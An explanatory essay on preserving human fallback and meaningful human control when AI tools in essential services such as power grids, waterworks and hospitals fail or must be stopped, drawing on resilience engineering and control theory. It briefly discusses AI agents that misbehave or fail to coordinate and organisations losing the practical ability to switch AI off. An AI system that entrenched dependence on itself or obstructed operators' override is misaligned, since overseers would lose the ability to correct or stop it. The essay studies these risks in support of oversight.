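# Keeping people able to run essential services when AI tools fail

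## What does the principle ask for?

Power grids, waterworks, hospitals and air traffic control are starting to use AI to sort information, forecast demand and, in some cases, run equipment. One design principle for such services is that people must stay able to intervene, and to keep the service going if the AI fails or someone switches it off. The idea belongs partly to AI safety, where researchers worry about systems that nobody can correct or stop, and partly to the much older work of keeping infrastructure running through storms and equipment failures. The duty falls on the service provider, the organisation that runs the service, rather than on the company that supplies the AI.

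When a power line carries more than its limit, the control system in an electricity control room displays a text message such as "ALPHA STATION LINE BETA 500 KV OVERLOAD 105 MVA LIMIT 100MVA", an example from Kelly (2024), *Control Room of the Future*, a report for Australia's national science agency. Kelly expects the flow of such data to keep growing while the number of operators stays roughly constant, which is why there is interest in AI that sorts alarms. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), where Kelly works, has built an application named aLLarMa around a large language model. It ranks alarms, answers questions in plain English and, in the version that EPRI (2026) presented in March, suggests basic actions. Anyone can try it online, so it is a fair example of what these tools do, but a public demonstration doesn't show that control rooms already depend on one. The National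 Laboratory of the Rockies' *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes a similar prototype that reads the alarms, proposes a step such as rerunning a power-flow calculation or changing the output of generators, and waits for the operator to answer yes or no.

Kelly divides an operator's work into making sense of a situation, deciding what to do, and doing it. An alarm tool mostly does the first. If it fails during a storm, operators have to read the raw list themselves and work out which alarm marks the cause and which ones follow from it, while new alarms keep arriving. By Kelly's account, data overload had already made this sense making harder. Operators then decide and act through the same switching controls and telephones as before.

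### Overriding, stopping and running without

Talk of "human control" tends to run together three abilities that a control room can have or lack separately:

1. Overriding one decision. The operator answers no to a proposed action, or attends to an alarm that the tool put at the bottom of the list.
2. Stopping the tool. Someone with the authority to do so turns it off, or cuts its connection to the equipment.
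3. Running the service without it. People assume the tool's work while the service continues (a takeover) and carry on for as long as the tool is unavailable or untrusted. The people, procedures and equipment prepared for this make up the fallback.

A provider can be good at overriding and stopping an AI tool and still be unable to run the service without it. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through an invented case at a chemical plant. For three years, an AI layer has helped choose the settings of a distillation column and sorted its alarms. Then it starts to recommend more aggressive operation, the column oscillates, and the security staff suspect tampering. The operators declare an emergency and switch the AI off, as they should. The alarm list then fills with noise. Newer staff are unsure of the normal manual settings, and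 one junior operator realises that they have never run this column without the AI except in training slides. The participants had assumed that they would need 15 to 30 minutes to steady the unit, but they find that it could take considerably longer. Because the case uses no data from a real plant, it shows that this combination is possible and plausible, but not how common it is.

Unlike many essential services, the chemical plant can also shut down safely. Its independent safety systems can bring the unit to a safe state within seconds or tens of seconds, without help from the AI. The column then stands idle and the company loses money. A grid or an intensive care ward has no comparable safe state, because interrupting the service harms the people who depend on it.

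The ability to stop a tool is less useful when nobody can work without it. A shift supervisor who knows that the service will collapse ten minutes after the tool is switched off will hesitate to use their authority to stop it, even when it is behaving oddly.

Often a tool stops working without anyone choosing to stop it. Virtualization Review's *AI Can Be a Single Point of Failure for Lean Teams* (2026) points out that, in computer operations, restoring an assistant's interface doesn't help while its model, login service or data source is still down. EPRI offers aLLarMa either on a local server or laptop with no internet connection, or in a private cloud that calls a model elsewhere. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, shows the Rockies laboratory's alarm tool running on a model on the premises. A local installation removes some causes of failure, most importantly the loss of an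 outside network, but it can still break or be compromised by an attacker. When a local or cloud tool is down, an override button doesn't help, and the service continues only if people can run it without the tool.

### Which services count as essential

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), usually known as the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, provides a convenient starting list of the services at stake. It defines an essential service as one that is "crucial" for maintaining vital functions of society, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. Its annex names eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and the production, processing and distribution of food. Transport includes air traffic control.

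The principle needs a slightly different definition of an essential service from the Directive's, because it concerns the hours and days after a tool stops. Here, a service is essential if interrupting it soon endangers life, health, safety or the working of society. Hospitals and water suppliers easily qualify. The Directive also covers stock exchanges, but whether one qualifies here depends on how long it stays shut. The Directive excludes public bodies that work in law enforcement, public security or defence, although a police dispatch room would clearly count as essential here.

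The principle is also limited to AI tools that advise, triage, optimise or control within the essential service itself. It does not cover a chatbot that drafts a water company's letters, because the water supply continues without it.

### What the AI was doing before it stopped

The fallback depends heavily on the AI's place in the chain between information and equipment.

The easiest case is AI that only advises. Idaho National Laboratory's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* covers models that passively observe the grid and classify faults. They have no control authority, and the core protection scheme works independently of them against severe faults. If such a model stops, nothing physical happens. The fallback requires the original information in a readable form and people who can read it quickly enough. The laboratory acknowledges that much of the model's speed is wasted as long as a human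 must review each finding.

Other AI systems supervise existing automation. In most documented chemical plants, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, AI recommends or adjusts setpoints, the target values for variables such as temperature and pressure that conventional controllers then maintain. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an AI layer that coordinates the separate programs in an electricity distribution control room and briefs operators on the results. If that layer fails, operators go back to starting and interpreting each study by hand. If a setpoint optimiser fails, the controllers beneath it can keep using the last targets they received. This is reassuring at first but becomes dangerous as conditions change and the targets no longer suit them. A fallback for the optimiser therefore needs safe default settings, staff who can choose new ones, and someone to coordinate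 neighbouring units, which the AI may have been doing largely unnoticed.

Direct control is the hardest case. The same post cites a 35-day field test by the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR, followed by deployments at ENEOS Materials, in which AI trained by reinforcement learning (roughly, by trial and error) ran specific plant units through the main control system. Separate safety systems remained responsible for emergency shutdown. If such an AI stops, something else has to start moving the valves within the time the process tolerates. Some tasks are too fast for a person to take over. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give the example of balancing load on a grid within milliseconds, and they accept full automation there if it works within preset safety limits and has fallback mechanisms. The immediate fallback for such a task has to be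 another machine, preferably a simple one. People then decide how to run the network in its reduced state.

Sharma and Pursiainen sort arrangements by the human's role: absent during routine operation, supervising with the power to interrupt, approving each high-consequence action, or setting goals and limits from above. Their scheme describes who decides while the AI is working, not whether anyone can cope once it has stopped. The two questions overlap in the supervising role, where the human may have to "reclaim control" and therefore must still know how to do the job.

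A tool can also drift from one level to another without anyone reclassifying it. An alarm assistant that needs a yes or no from the operator is formally an adviser. If the operator answers yes every time for a year, the assistant is in practice directing the equipment, and the provider should plan the fallback for a tool that does so.

### What published principles cover

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Governments revised it in 2024, and principle 1.4 now calls for mechanisms so that AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The Recommendation is not legally binding; the OECD describes such texts as political commitments.

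That wording covers overriding and stopping an AI system that is misbehaving, so a tool that has merely gone offline would not trigger it. One could argue that it also covers what happens after a shutdown, since a hospital has not "safely" decommissioned an AI tool if patients come to harm the next morning, but this is a generous reading. The OECD's explanatory page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* focuses on traceability and risk management and never mentions continuity of service. Elsewhere in the Recommendation, governments undertake to equip people with the skills to use AI, but there is no mention of skills for working without it.

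*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* comes from a very different group. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the press release that announced it in March (Hardin, 2026), a coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures, progressive organisations and AI researchers wrote its 33 principles in a series of workshops. More than 900 people have signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Under the heading "Meaningful Human Control", *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) states that humans should have the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". A separate clause requires powerful AI systems to have an off-switch that lets human operators shut them down promptly.

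The signatories ask for "capacity" to override, which people hold and can lose, whereas the OECD's mechanisms are features of a machine or an organisation. But no clause requires that anyone be able to run a service after the AI is switched off. The closest is a line on "enfeeblement", which calls for AI designed to empower its users instead of weakening them. Another clause reserves for humans the choice of "how and whether" to delegate decisions. People would seem to have little choice about whether to delegate if nobody in the control room could still do the job, but this is an inference from the text, and the signatories did not spell it out.

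The two documents also differ on how to stop an AI system. The OECD calls for stopping it safely, and the Declaration calls for stopping it promptly. When the AI only gives advice, a prompt stop is also a safe one. When it is moving valves, a prompt stop can be unsafe, and the provider needs a prepared fallback to do both.

Neither group was writing specifically about infrastructure, so the omission mostly reflects their subject, which is AI systems and how to restrain them. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive focuses instead on the service, and defines resilience as the ability to withstand and recover from incidents of any kind. The principle combines these two concerns.

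### What the principle does not claim

Under the principle, people must remain able to direct the whole fallback and to do the parts of it that no other working equipment will do. The fallback can include conventional software, automatic protection and spare equipment, so people need not do all the work by hand. Virtualization Review recommends that a recovery plan sort functions into those that can continue without AI, those that need another tool or provider, and those that go back to human operators.

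The fallback only has to meet a minimum service level, which is the lowest output, quality and speed that still protect the people who depend on the service. A hospital can postpone routine operations and keep its emergency department open. A grid operator can run a more expensive mix of power stations for a day. The EU Directive includes a related idea. When governments judge how critical a provider is, they consider how important it is for maintaining a "sufficient level" of the service, given the alternatives. How much the principle demands depends on where the minimum is set, and a provider that sets its own can make it low enough to pass any test.

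Finally, the principle constrains particular uses of AI in essential services, but it is not an argument for keeping AI out of them. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise set aside whether to use AI in infrastructure and ask how to limit and supervise its autonomy there. A provider that cannot hold its minimum service level without a given tool has to rely on the tool less, train or hire more people, or install a simpler backup. All of these are expensive, and the pressures that Kelly describes make them more so. If alarms multiply while the number of operators stays flat, the same few people will face more alarms when the tool is off than their predecessors did before anyone had it.

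## What does resilience engineering add to making AI reliable?

Buying an AI tool that seldom fails is the most direct way to keep a service running, but it is not enough. Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that studies how people and organisations cope with events they did not plan for, explains why. Researchers in the field distinguish between reliability, robustness and resilience, which people tend to use interchangeably in everyday speech. The alarm tool in an electricity control room can illustrate all three, though the details here are invented.

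Reliability means failing rarely. A tool that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for just under nine hours a year, and the harm depends on when those hours fall. They do almost no harm if they are scattered over calm nights, but they could also fall during the year's worst storm, when the tool has the most alarms to process and the operators need it most.

Robustness means withstanding disturbances that someone anticipated. The provider expects the internet connection to drop, so it installs a local copy of the tool. It expects bursts of alarms, so it tests the tool on recordings from the last three storms.

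Resilience is the capacity to cope with a disturbance that nobody anticipated. Suppose a storm damages the equipment that carries measurements from a dozen substations, and the equipment keeps sending the last values it received. The tool ranks alarms using those values, but it still runs fast and passes its own health checks. Then a repair crew phones to report a dead line that the screen shows as carrying power. With no procedure to follow, the operators work out which substations are affected, stop trusting the ranking for those, divide the raw alarms by region and ask a neighbouring control room to watch the shared lines. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a blog post about software operations, describes the general case, in which people inside a system change how it works and get it functioning again after a kind of trouble that nobody designed it for.

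A system can be reliable without being resilient. Woods (2022) describes such systems as "reliable and brittle" in the slide set *Resilience is a Verb*.

### From spacecraft losses to a definition

David Woods, an engineering professor at Ohio State University, is one of the founders of resilience engineering. His early cases came from NASA, which suffered three failures in space exploration in 1999 and lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after years of pressure to work "faster, better, cheaper". In 2004 a small group of safety researchers met in Sweden, and in 2006 Woods, Erik Hollnagel and Nancy Leveson edited the field's first major volume, *Resilience Engineering*. In his chapter, *Essential Characteristics of Resilience*, Woods points out that all systems adapt to some extent, so he reserves "resilience" for handling disruptions that a system's existing ways of adapting don't cover.

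Other people went on using the word differently. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, sorted the uses into four:

1. Rebound, or returning to normal after a shock.
2. Robustness, which many people simply call resilience.
3. Graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system to its limits. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at the limit.
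4. Sustained adaptability, or being able to go on adapting to new surprises as conditions change over the years.

Improving one kind of resilience can weaken another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, which deals with US military infrastructure, gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make it harder to rebound. AI tools probably involve similar trade-offs. Building an alarm tool deep into the control system may protect the tool from network faults but make it harder to run the control room without it.

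### What the four potentials ask of a provider

Hollnagel described resilience in terms of what an organisation must be able to do. The blog post *Resilience times four* (2015) summarises these abilities, usually called the four potentials, as responding to events, monitoring developments, anticipating future threats and learning. Hollnagel's framework predates current AI tools, so what follows applies it to the control room.

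Responding requires operators to have immediate access to the raw alarm list, permission to abandon the tool's ranking, and enough recent practice with the raw list to work from it under pressure. Monitoring requires the provider to check how fresh the tool's data are and how heavily the operators are loaded, as well as whether the tool is running, because in the storm above it was running perfectly. It would also help to record how often operators disagree with the ranking, since a fall to zero might mean that the tool has become excellent or that nobody is checking any more.

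To anticipate, someone has to ask what will change next. The supplier may replace the underlying model, or large batteries on the grid may start producing alarm patterns the tool has never processed. Learning is the potential that providers are most likely to misdirect, because they normally investigate only events that ended badly. In the essay *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods recommends studying surprises that people handled well. For an AI tool, this means writing up the evening when an operator caught a bad ranking and no harm followed, since no incident report would record it.

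Woods's list in that essay shares anticipating, responding and learning with Hollnagel's, but has synchronising in place of monitoring. Synchronising means keeping people in different roles coordinated as events speed up. A control room that deals with field crews, neighbouring networks and an AI supplier seems to need both monitoring and synchronising.

### Running out of capacity

Woods's 2018 theory of graceful extensibility assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Every "unit", which can be a person, a team or a whole organisation, can handle only a limited range of demands, and events will eventually exceed that range. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) defines saturation as the point at which current demands have used up all of a unit's capacity. What remains before that point is the unit's capacity for manoeuvre.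 The risk of saturation depends on how this remaining capacity compares with current and approaching demands.

Some invented numbers show why this matters for AI. Suppose that each operator can deal with four items a minute, and that in a storm the tool condenses 25 alarms a minute into six items. The spare capacity, in items per minute, is then:

| Situation | Items arriving | Spare with three operators | Spare with two operators |
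|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet afternoon | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Storm, tool working | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Storm, tool off | 25 | −13 | −17 |

Measuring spare capacity only while the tool is on gives a misleading picture of how operators would cope without it. With the tool working, a manager could reasonably conclude that two operators would be enough, even in a storm, and that the third is unnecessary. Without the tool, neither two nor three operators can keep up, but the backlog grows by 17 alarms a minute with two, compared with 13 with three.

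When alarms pile up, real operators ignore those from minor equipment, call in a colleague from the day shift, or postpone planned switching work. This is graceful extensibility, in which a unit finds new resources and changes its priorities so that its performance declines slowly instead of collapsing. Woods gives the example of a hospital emergency department after a mass-casualty event. Such adjustments depend on available resources, such as a colleague who is free to help and still knows the job.

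No unit can stretch indefinitely, so the theory also considers how neighbouring units help each other. For example, a control room can take over the monitoring of a shared line from its neighbour, though its own work suffers somewhat. Woods uses the term reciprocity for a unit's willingness to give up some of its limited time now, trusting that others will return the help later. He argues that strict performance targets for each unit discourage reciprocity, because helping a neighbour makes a unit's own figures worse. If both control rooms rely on the same AI tool and lose it together, they will both need help at the same time and be unable to help each other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

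Woods also thinks that success makes systems more brittle. In *Resilience is a Verb* he draws on work by Jean Carlson and John Doyle, who showed in 2000 that systems optimised against expected disturbances can be fragile to unexpected ones. As average performance improves, he writes, large collapses make up a greater share of the remaining failures. He thinks such collapses are still fairly uncommon because people keep catching problems before they spread, so smoothly that managers hardly notice. A provider that automates those people's routine duties may also remove this work, which it never listed as a duty.

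### Three ways to break down

According to Woods, adaptive systems break down in three main ways, and a different skill offsets each one. All three kinds of breakdown can occur when an AI tool fails.

The simplest is decompensation, Woods's term for exhausting the capacity to respond as disturbances pile up faster than people can react. With three operators and the tool off, the room in the table accumulates 130 unread alarms in ten minutes. If the supervisor waits those ten minutes before calling for an extra operator, who takes another half an hour to arrive, there will be 520 unread alarms by then. The skill that offsets this is anticipation, which means calling when the storm is forecast or when the tool first behaves strangely, and accepting that some calls will turn out to have been unnecessary.

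Groups can also work at cross-purposes, each doing its own job well but making another's harder. Woods cites a study of patients waiting in an emergency department for a bed elsewhere in the hospital. Individual units protected themselves from overload, sometimes by reducing what the rest of the hospital could do. With an AI tool, a security team that suspects an attack might sensibly isolate the network, but cut off the data that operators need to work by hand. To avoid this, the two teams need to synchronise their actions, which is hard to improvise if they have never practised together.

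Finally, people can keep using an approach after conditions have changed. Woods's main example is the Columbia accident, where NASA discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. Operators might likewise keep trusting an alarm ranking that suited last year's grid. The fallback can also go out of date, if the manual procedure refers to a display that no longer exists. Woods recommends learning from small discrepancies before a failure occurs.

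### Right action, wrong world

Software can also persist with an outdated picture. Woods's slides for a December 2025 talk, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, address this problem in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over several steps with little supervision. Woods returns to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the actual world. It takes the action that is right according to the model, which can be harmful if the model is wrong.

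The alarm tool with the frozen measurements behaved like this. It had no bug in the usual sense, and its ranking was correct for the inputs it received, so it would pass a reliability test that compares its output with the correct output for the same data. More computing power or a second copy of the tool would not have helped, because the measurements would still have been stale. A telephone call from someone standing next to the line exposed the error. To overrule an AI tool that is confidently wrong, people need some information about the equipment that doesn't pass through the tool.

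Woods expects the problem to grow as people delegate more authority to more capable software, because the same mistake will then have larger consequences. He also points out that many services depend on shared layers of infrastructure. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, disrupted many apparently unrelated services, and outages at Microsoft's Azure and at Cloudflare followed within about a month. Overall, he thinks the current trajectory leads towards "safety and systems engineering malpractice".

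He proposes five directions for work:

- studying how automation helped or hindered people in past incidents, as Rayo and colleagues did in a 2025 re-analysis of eighteen aviation events
- managing which machines are doing what as a situation changes, a job that at present falls on people who have little support for it
- displaying what automated systems are going to do next, so that people can act before they do it
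- monitoring capacity for manoeuvre, so that people and software can adapt before they saturate
- testing how well people and software coordinate when something disrupts their work, and how well they resume afterwards

This is a research programme more than a set of finished methods. Woods acknowledges that there are custom examples of the displays of upcoming actions, but no tools for them that work at scale. He reports in his slides that AI assistance both helped and harmed as the difficulty of the problem varied, and that explanations from the AI did not improve the joint performance of person and machine. But the most detailed findings in the talk come from cockpits, where the automation is mostly conventional software and two trained pilots are always on duty. These findings support the claim that automated systems can obstruct the people who have to correct them, but eighteen aviation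 events can't show how often AI agents in a waterworks or a hospital would do so.

### Can anyone measure resilience before a crisis?

The main criticism of the field is that "resilience" is loosely defined and hard to measure until something has gone wrong. People in the field have made this criticism too. The 2006 volume included the heading "How Do We Recognise Resilience When We See It?". The abstract of Hollnagel's 2009 chapter, *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, notes a growing need for a clear definition and practical methods. Woods called the concept "hyper-popular" in 2015. Yu, Rao and colleagues still saw clarifying how the schools fit together as a first step in *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex Systems and Networks* (2016).

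The disagreement matters in practice. *The four cornerstones* defines a resilient system as one that can adjust before, during or after disturbances and continue to perform as required. *Resilience Engineering*, Baxter's summary from the University of St Andrews, includes both anticipated and unanticipated trouble. On either definition, a provider that installs a local copy of its alarm tool could claim to have become more resilient. On Woods's narrower definition, it has only become more robust, and it may handle surprises no better than before. A regulator that requires "resilience" without saying which kind could easily get only the local copy.

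The harder problem is measuring adaptive capacity, which exists before anyone uses it, as Woods emphasises, but mostly becomes visible in use. This invites circular reasoning, in which a service is labelled resilient or brittle because it survived or collapsed, and the label is then used to explain the outcome. The case studies behind the theory are open to this criticism because researchers knew how each case had ended. Resilience also carries a risk of complacency. The International Risk Governance Center (IRGC, 2018) lists as a possible drawback that resilience may fail to discourage inappropriate risk-seeking. For example, a provider might accept a worse AI tool because it expects its resourceful operators to cope.

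Woods answers the charge of vagueness by keeping the four meanings separate. For measurement, he proposes tracking the risk of saturation, which can in principle be estimated before a collapse. This works best for machines. Woods cites a flight-control algorithm that he and two colleagues demonstrated in 2016, which applies the idea to the handover of control after an anomaly. An aircraft's control surfaces have known physical limits, so their remaining range can be calculated, but an operator's limits vary with fatigue, experience and the type of problem. A provider could still count unread alarms or record how long calls for help go unanswered, though these proxies would miss some of what matters.

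More practically, *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) proposes including human resilience in evaluations of AI systems. Most evaluations measure how well people perform with the tool. The paper would add trials in which researchers introduce controlled errors into the AI's output and record whether users notice, how long help takes to arrive and how long it takes to restore acceptable performance. In another condition, researchers would temporarily remove the tool to see whether the work continues safely. Repeating these measurements over months would show whether people are getting worse at working without the tool while their performance with it improves, a decline that could go unnoticed when productivity figures look excellent.

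Nobody has yet shown that scores on such trials predict how a service copes with a real crisis. Liu and colleagues accept that current AI studies mainly measure task performance and reliance on the tool, and that direct measures of resilience are still missing. Definitions of resilience also vary, and theirs includes individual emotional resilience and support from colleagues as well as the organisation's ability to recover. Their evidence that resilience can be trained comes partly from general workplace programmes, where a meta-analysis of 37 studies found a small average effect of 0.21 standard deviations. The effect was 0.26 soon after training and 0.07 at later follow-up. Those programmes did not teach people to run a grid by hand, so the figures are weak evidence about operators' skills, although the decline is a reason to repeat any training.

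Another limitation of a planned trial is that repetition removes the surprise. Once a provider has rehearsed the loss of its alarm tool ten times, that loss is an anticipated disturbance, and the trial measures robustness. Robustness is still worth having, since a tool going offline is the most foreseeable failure. To learn how operators handle surprise, the provider has to vary the exercise. It could, for instance, feed the tool plausible but outdated data without telling the operators what is wrong, then observe what they do when the procedure no longer covers the situation.

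Woods lists three reasons organisations give for not investing in resilience: serious surprises are rare, prevention keeps improving, and when people respond badly it is because they didn't follow the rules. He calls these wrong "empirically, technically, and theoretically". That is too sweeping, because his argument rests on cases instead of failure rates, and paying for spare capacity may not be worthwhile if failures really are rare and their consequences mild. For an essential service, the consequences are not mild, and improving prevention creates a problem of its own. As an AI tool improves, its operators have fewer occasions to work without it, so the provider has less recent evidence of whether they still can, even as its evidence about the tool gets better.

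## Is the ability to take over the same as meaningful human control?

The ability to take over is not the same as meaningful human control. Operators who can run a service without its AI tool may still miss the tool's mistakes while it is running, or have no authority to overrule it. Others have full authority over a tool but can't run the service without it. Philosophers and arms-control campaigners use "meaningful human control" to mean something more demanding than either ability or authority, which covers what a system does while it works and who answers for the results. In an essential service, it is hard to have much of this control without a fallback.

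### A phrase from the weapons debate

In 2012 the US Department of Defense required that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes this as arguably the first official reference to human control.

The word "meaningful" came from Article 36, a British organisation that works on limiting harm from weapons. The UK government had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, but a Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that could fire based on its sensors alone, and said this could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that some human always sets the parameters of a weapon's mission, so this much control is not enough. It called for meaningful control over each individual attack.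 The operator would need adequate information about the target and its surroundings, would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and would be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must involve more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, people shortened it to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that it was no longer clear whether they meant control over each attack, over the weapon, or over its critical functions. In a control room, "control" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean overriding a decision, stopping the AI tool, or running the service without it.

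Fallbacks played little part in this debate because usually nothing happens when the operator of an armed drone withholds an attack. Article 36 mentions an exception, the automatic anti-missile guns that some warships carry. Switching one off while a missile approaches could sink the ship. Essential services are more like the anti-missile gun because they usually have no safe state to stop in.

### Tracking and tracing

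By the late 2010s many governments and scholars endorsed meaningful human control, but there was no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) built one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They drew on the philosophy of free will, starting with John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of "guidance control", the kind of control that makes people responsible for what they do. It requires that the process leading to a person's action respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise that a stranger outside needs help and still be unable to leave the house, so the process fails to respond to a reason the person accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat operators, software and equipment as one long decision process, and adapt both requirements to it.

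Their first condition is tracking, which means that the whole system would behave differently if the relevant human reasons or the relevant facts were different. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Its answers were right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The alarm tool that ranked alarms from frozen measurements fails this condition for a similar reason, since it would have produced the same ranking whether or not the line was live.

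A system can also track some reasons and miss others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on the next action, and distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car might respond well to every reason to brake or give way and still ignore the passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an optimiser in a waterworks could run each pump efficiently while gradually emptying the reservoir that the fire service relies on.

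The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons a system must respond to. Designers' or legislators' reasons can count as well as operators', and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. Choosing the relevant reasons is therefore a moral and political decision that the theory doesn't settle.

Under the second condition, tracing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the system's conduct lead back to at least one person who designs or operates it and who understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. Responsibility can come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because of the decision to drink. With AI, someone else may have made the earlier decision. A pilot, for example, should check before take-off that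 the cockpit systems will allow them to do their duty. A pilot who skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision is responsible for it. If the pilot checked properly but the designers had misunderstood their own system, the designers may be responsible.

### Four properties that engineers can design for

These conditions are too abstract to build from directly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned them into four properties that a combined system of people and AI should have:

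1. Explicit moral limits on use. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving may operate. The researchers would add what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hospital might let a tool order the waiting list but forbid it to allocate the last intensive-care bed.
2. Compatible pictures of the situation. People and AI need representations of the task, and of each other's limits, that fit together. The dangerous case is a driver who thinks the car is steering while the software treats the driver as being in control.
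3. Ability and authority to match responsibility. People should be responsible only for what they have authority to do, and have authority only over what they are able to do. Ability includes skill, information, equipment and time.
4. Links between what the AI does and what people decided. Those who make morally important decisions should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and investigators should be able to find those decisions afterwards.

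The third property is closest to the ability to take over. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues stress that giving people final authority achieves little if they lack the ability to use it. The other properties apply mainly while the AI is working, and a provider could neglect them all and still have an excellent fallback.

The researchers, from engineering, computer science, philosophy and design, developed the properties through structured brainstorming, so the list is a reasoned proposal, not a finding about which systems stay under control. Researchers in other fields have started to measure control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measures of drivers' behaviour in partially automated cars with the drivers' own sense of control. A similar study of an essential service would also need to remove the automation, since operators can feel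 fully in control of a tool until it fails.

### Can people control what they cannot afford to stop?

Neither tracking nor tracing explicitly requires a fallback. A short argument supplies the connection:

1. People control a system only if they can refuse or stop it when they have reason to.
2. They cannot reasonably stop it if that would end an essential service that has no substitute.
3. So people control AI in an essential service only if there is a substitute for it.

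Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come close to this view. They observe that an organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Their paper is a conceptual analysis without data, so the argument depends on its premises.

Tracking theorists would dispute the first premise. A learner driver in a car with dual controls might turn right, as she intended, when her instructor would have overruled any attempt to turn left. She couldn't have gone any other way, but she still steered the car and is responsible for the turn. Fischer and Ravizza's theory allows for this because it requires the process behind an action to be responsive to reasons, but doesn't require the person to be able to act otherwise. By the same logic, software that balances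 a grid in milliseconds could be under the control of the engineers who set its limits, even though nobody can step in while it acts.

Baum and colleagues develop this kind of control for AI agents. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while reviewing broad patterns later would be too coarse to protect, say, a student's confidential news. They propose "anticipatory oversight", in which the leader sets out rules, values and limits beforehand, lets the agent work, then inspects the logs and revises the instructions. This resembles what a good manager does when delegating, except that the leader has to spell out the unwritten expectations that the organisation's staff would have picked up.

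This objection is partly right. Control doesn't require someone to be able to interrupt every action, so the first premise needs weakening. But tracking concerns what would happen if people's reasons changed, and they may acquire a reason to stop using the system altogether. Suppose engineers discover that the grid-balancing software has a serious security hole. If the grid cannot run without the software, the software stays on, just as it would have if they had found nothing. It may stay within every limit they set, but the arrangement as a whole no longer responds to their reasons. Similarly, the dual controls would make a difference to the learner if she no longer wanted to turn right.

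Anticipatory oversight also depends on intervention. Baum and colleagues present it as a complement to live oversight, and their instructions include tripwires and conditions for handing work over. Work can only be handed over to someone who can do it, so the first premise should require that somebody, at some level, can stop relying on the system soon enough for it to help. That might be an engineering team with a week to replace grid-balancing software that has a security hole, or an operator with twenty minutes to take over from a tool that doses drinking water.

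One objection to the second premise is that a harmful option is still an option. Grid operators sometimes cut off whole districts to save the rest of the network, so interrupting an essential service can be reasonable if the alternative is worse.

Suppose an operator thinks a tool is faulty with probability *p*. A faulty tool left running will do harm *H*. Stopping the tool prevents that harm but causes harm *C* by interrupting or degrading the service. Comparing expected harms, the operator should stop the tool when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. In the invented figures below, stopping causes 100 units of harm without a fallback and 5 with one.

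| Harm if a faulty tool keeps running | Suspicion needed to stop it, no fallback | Suspicion needed to stop it, with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Never worth stopping | 6.25% |
| 200 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 0.25% |

So the second premise is false for extreme dangers. If a faulty tool could do 2,000 units of harm, a 5 per cent suspicion justifies stopping it even without a fallback. But the premise describes ordinary trouble quite well. A tool doing moderate harm stays on even when everyone is certain it is faulty, and one that might do somewhat more harm stays on until a fault is about as likely as not. Since the first signs of a fault are usually ambiguous, operators without a fallback will tend to wait. Real operators don't have these numbers, and they may be even more inclined to wait because they are certain to be blamed for an outage but might not be blamed for a faulty tool.

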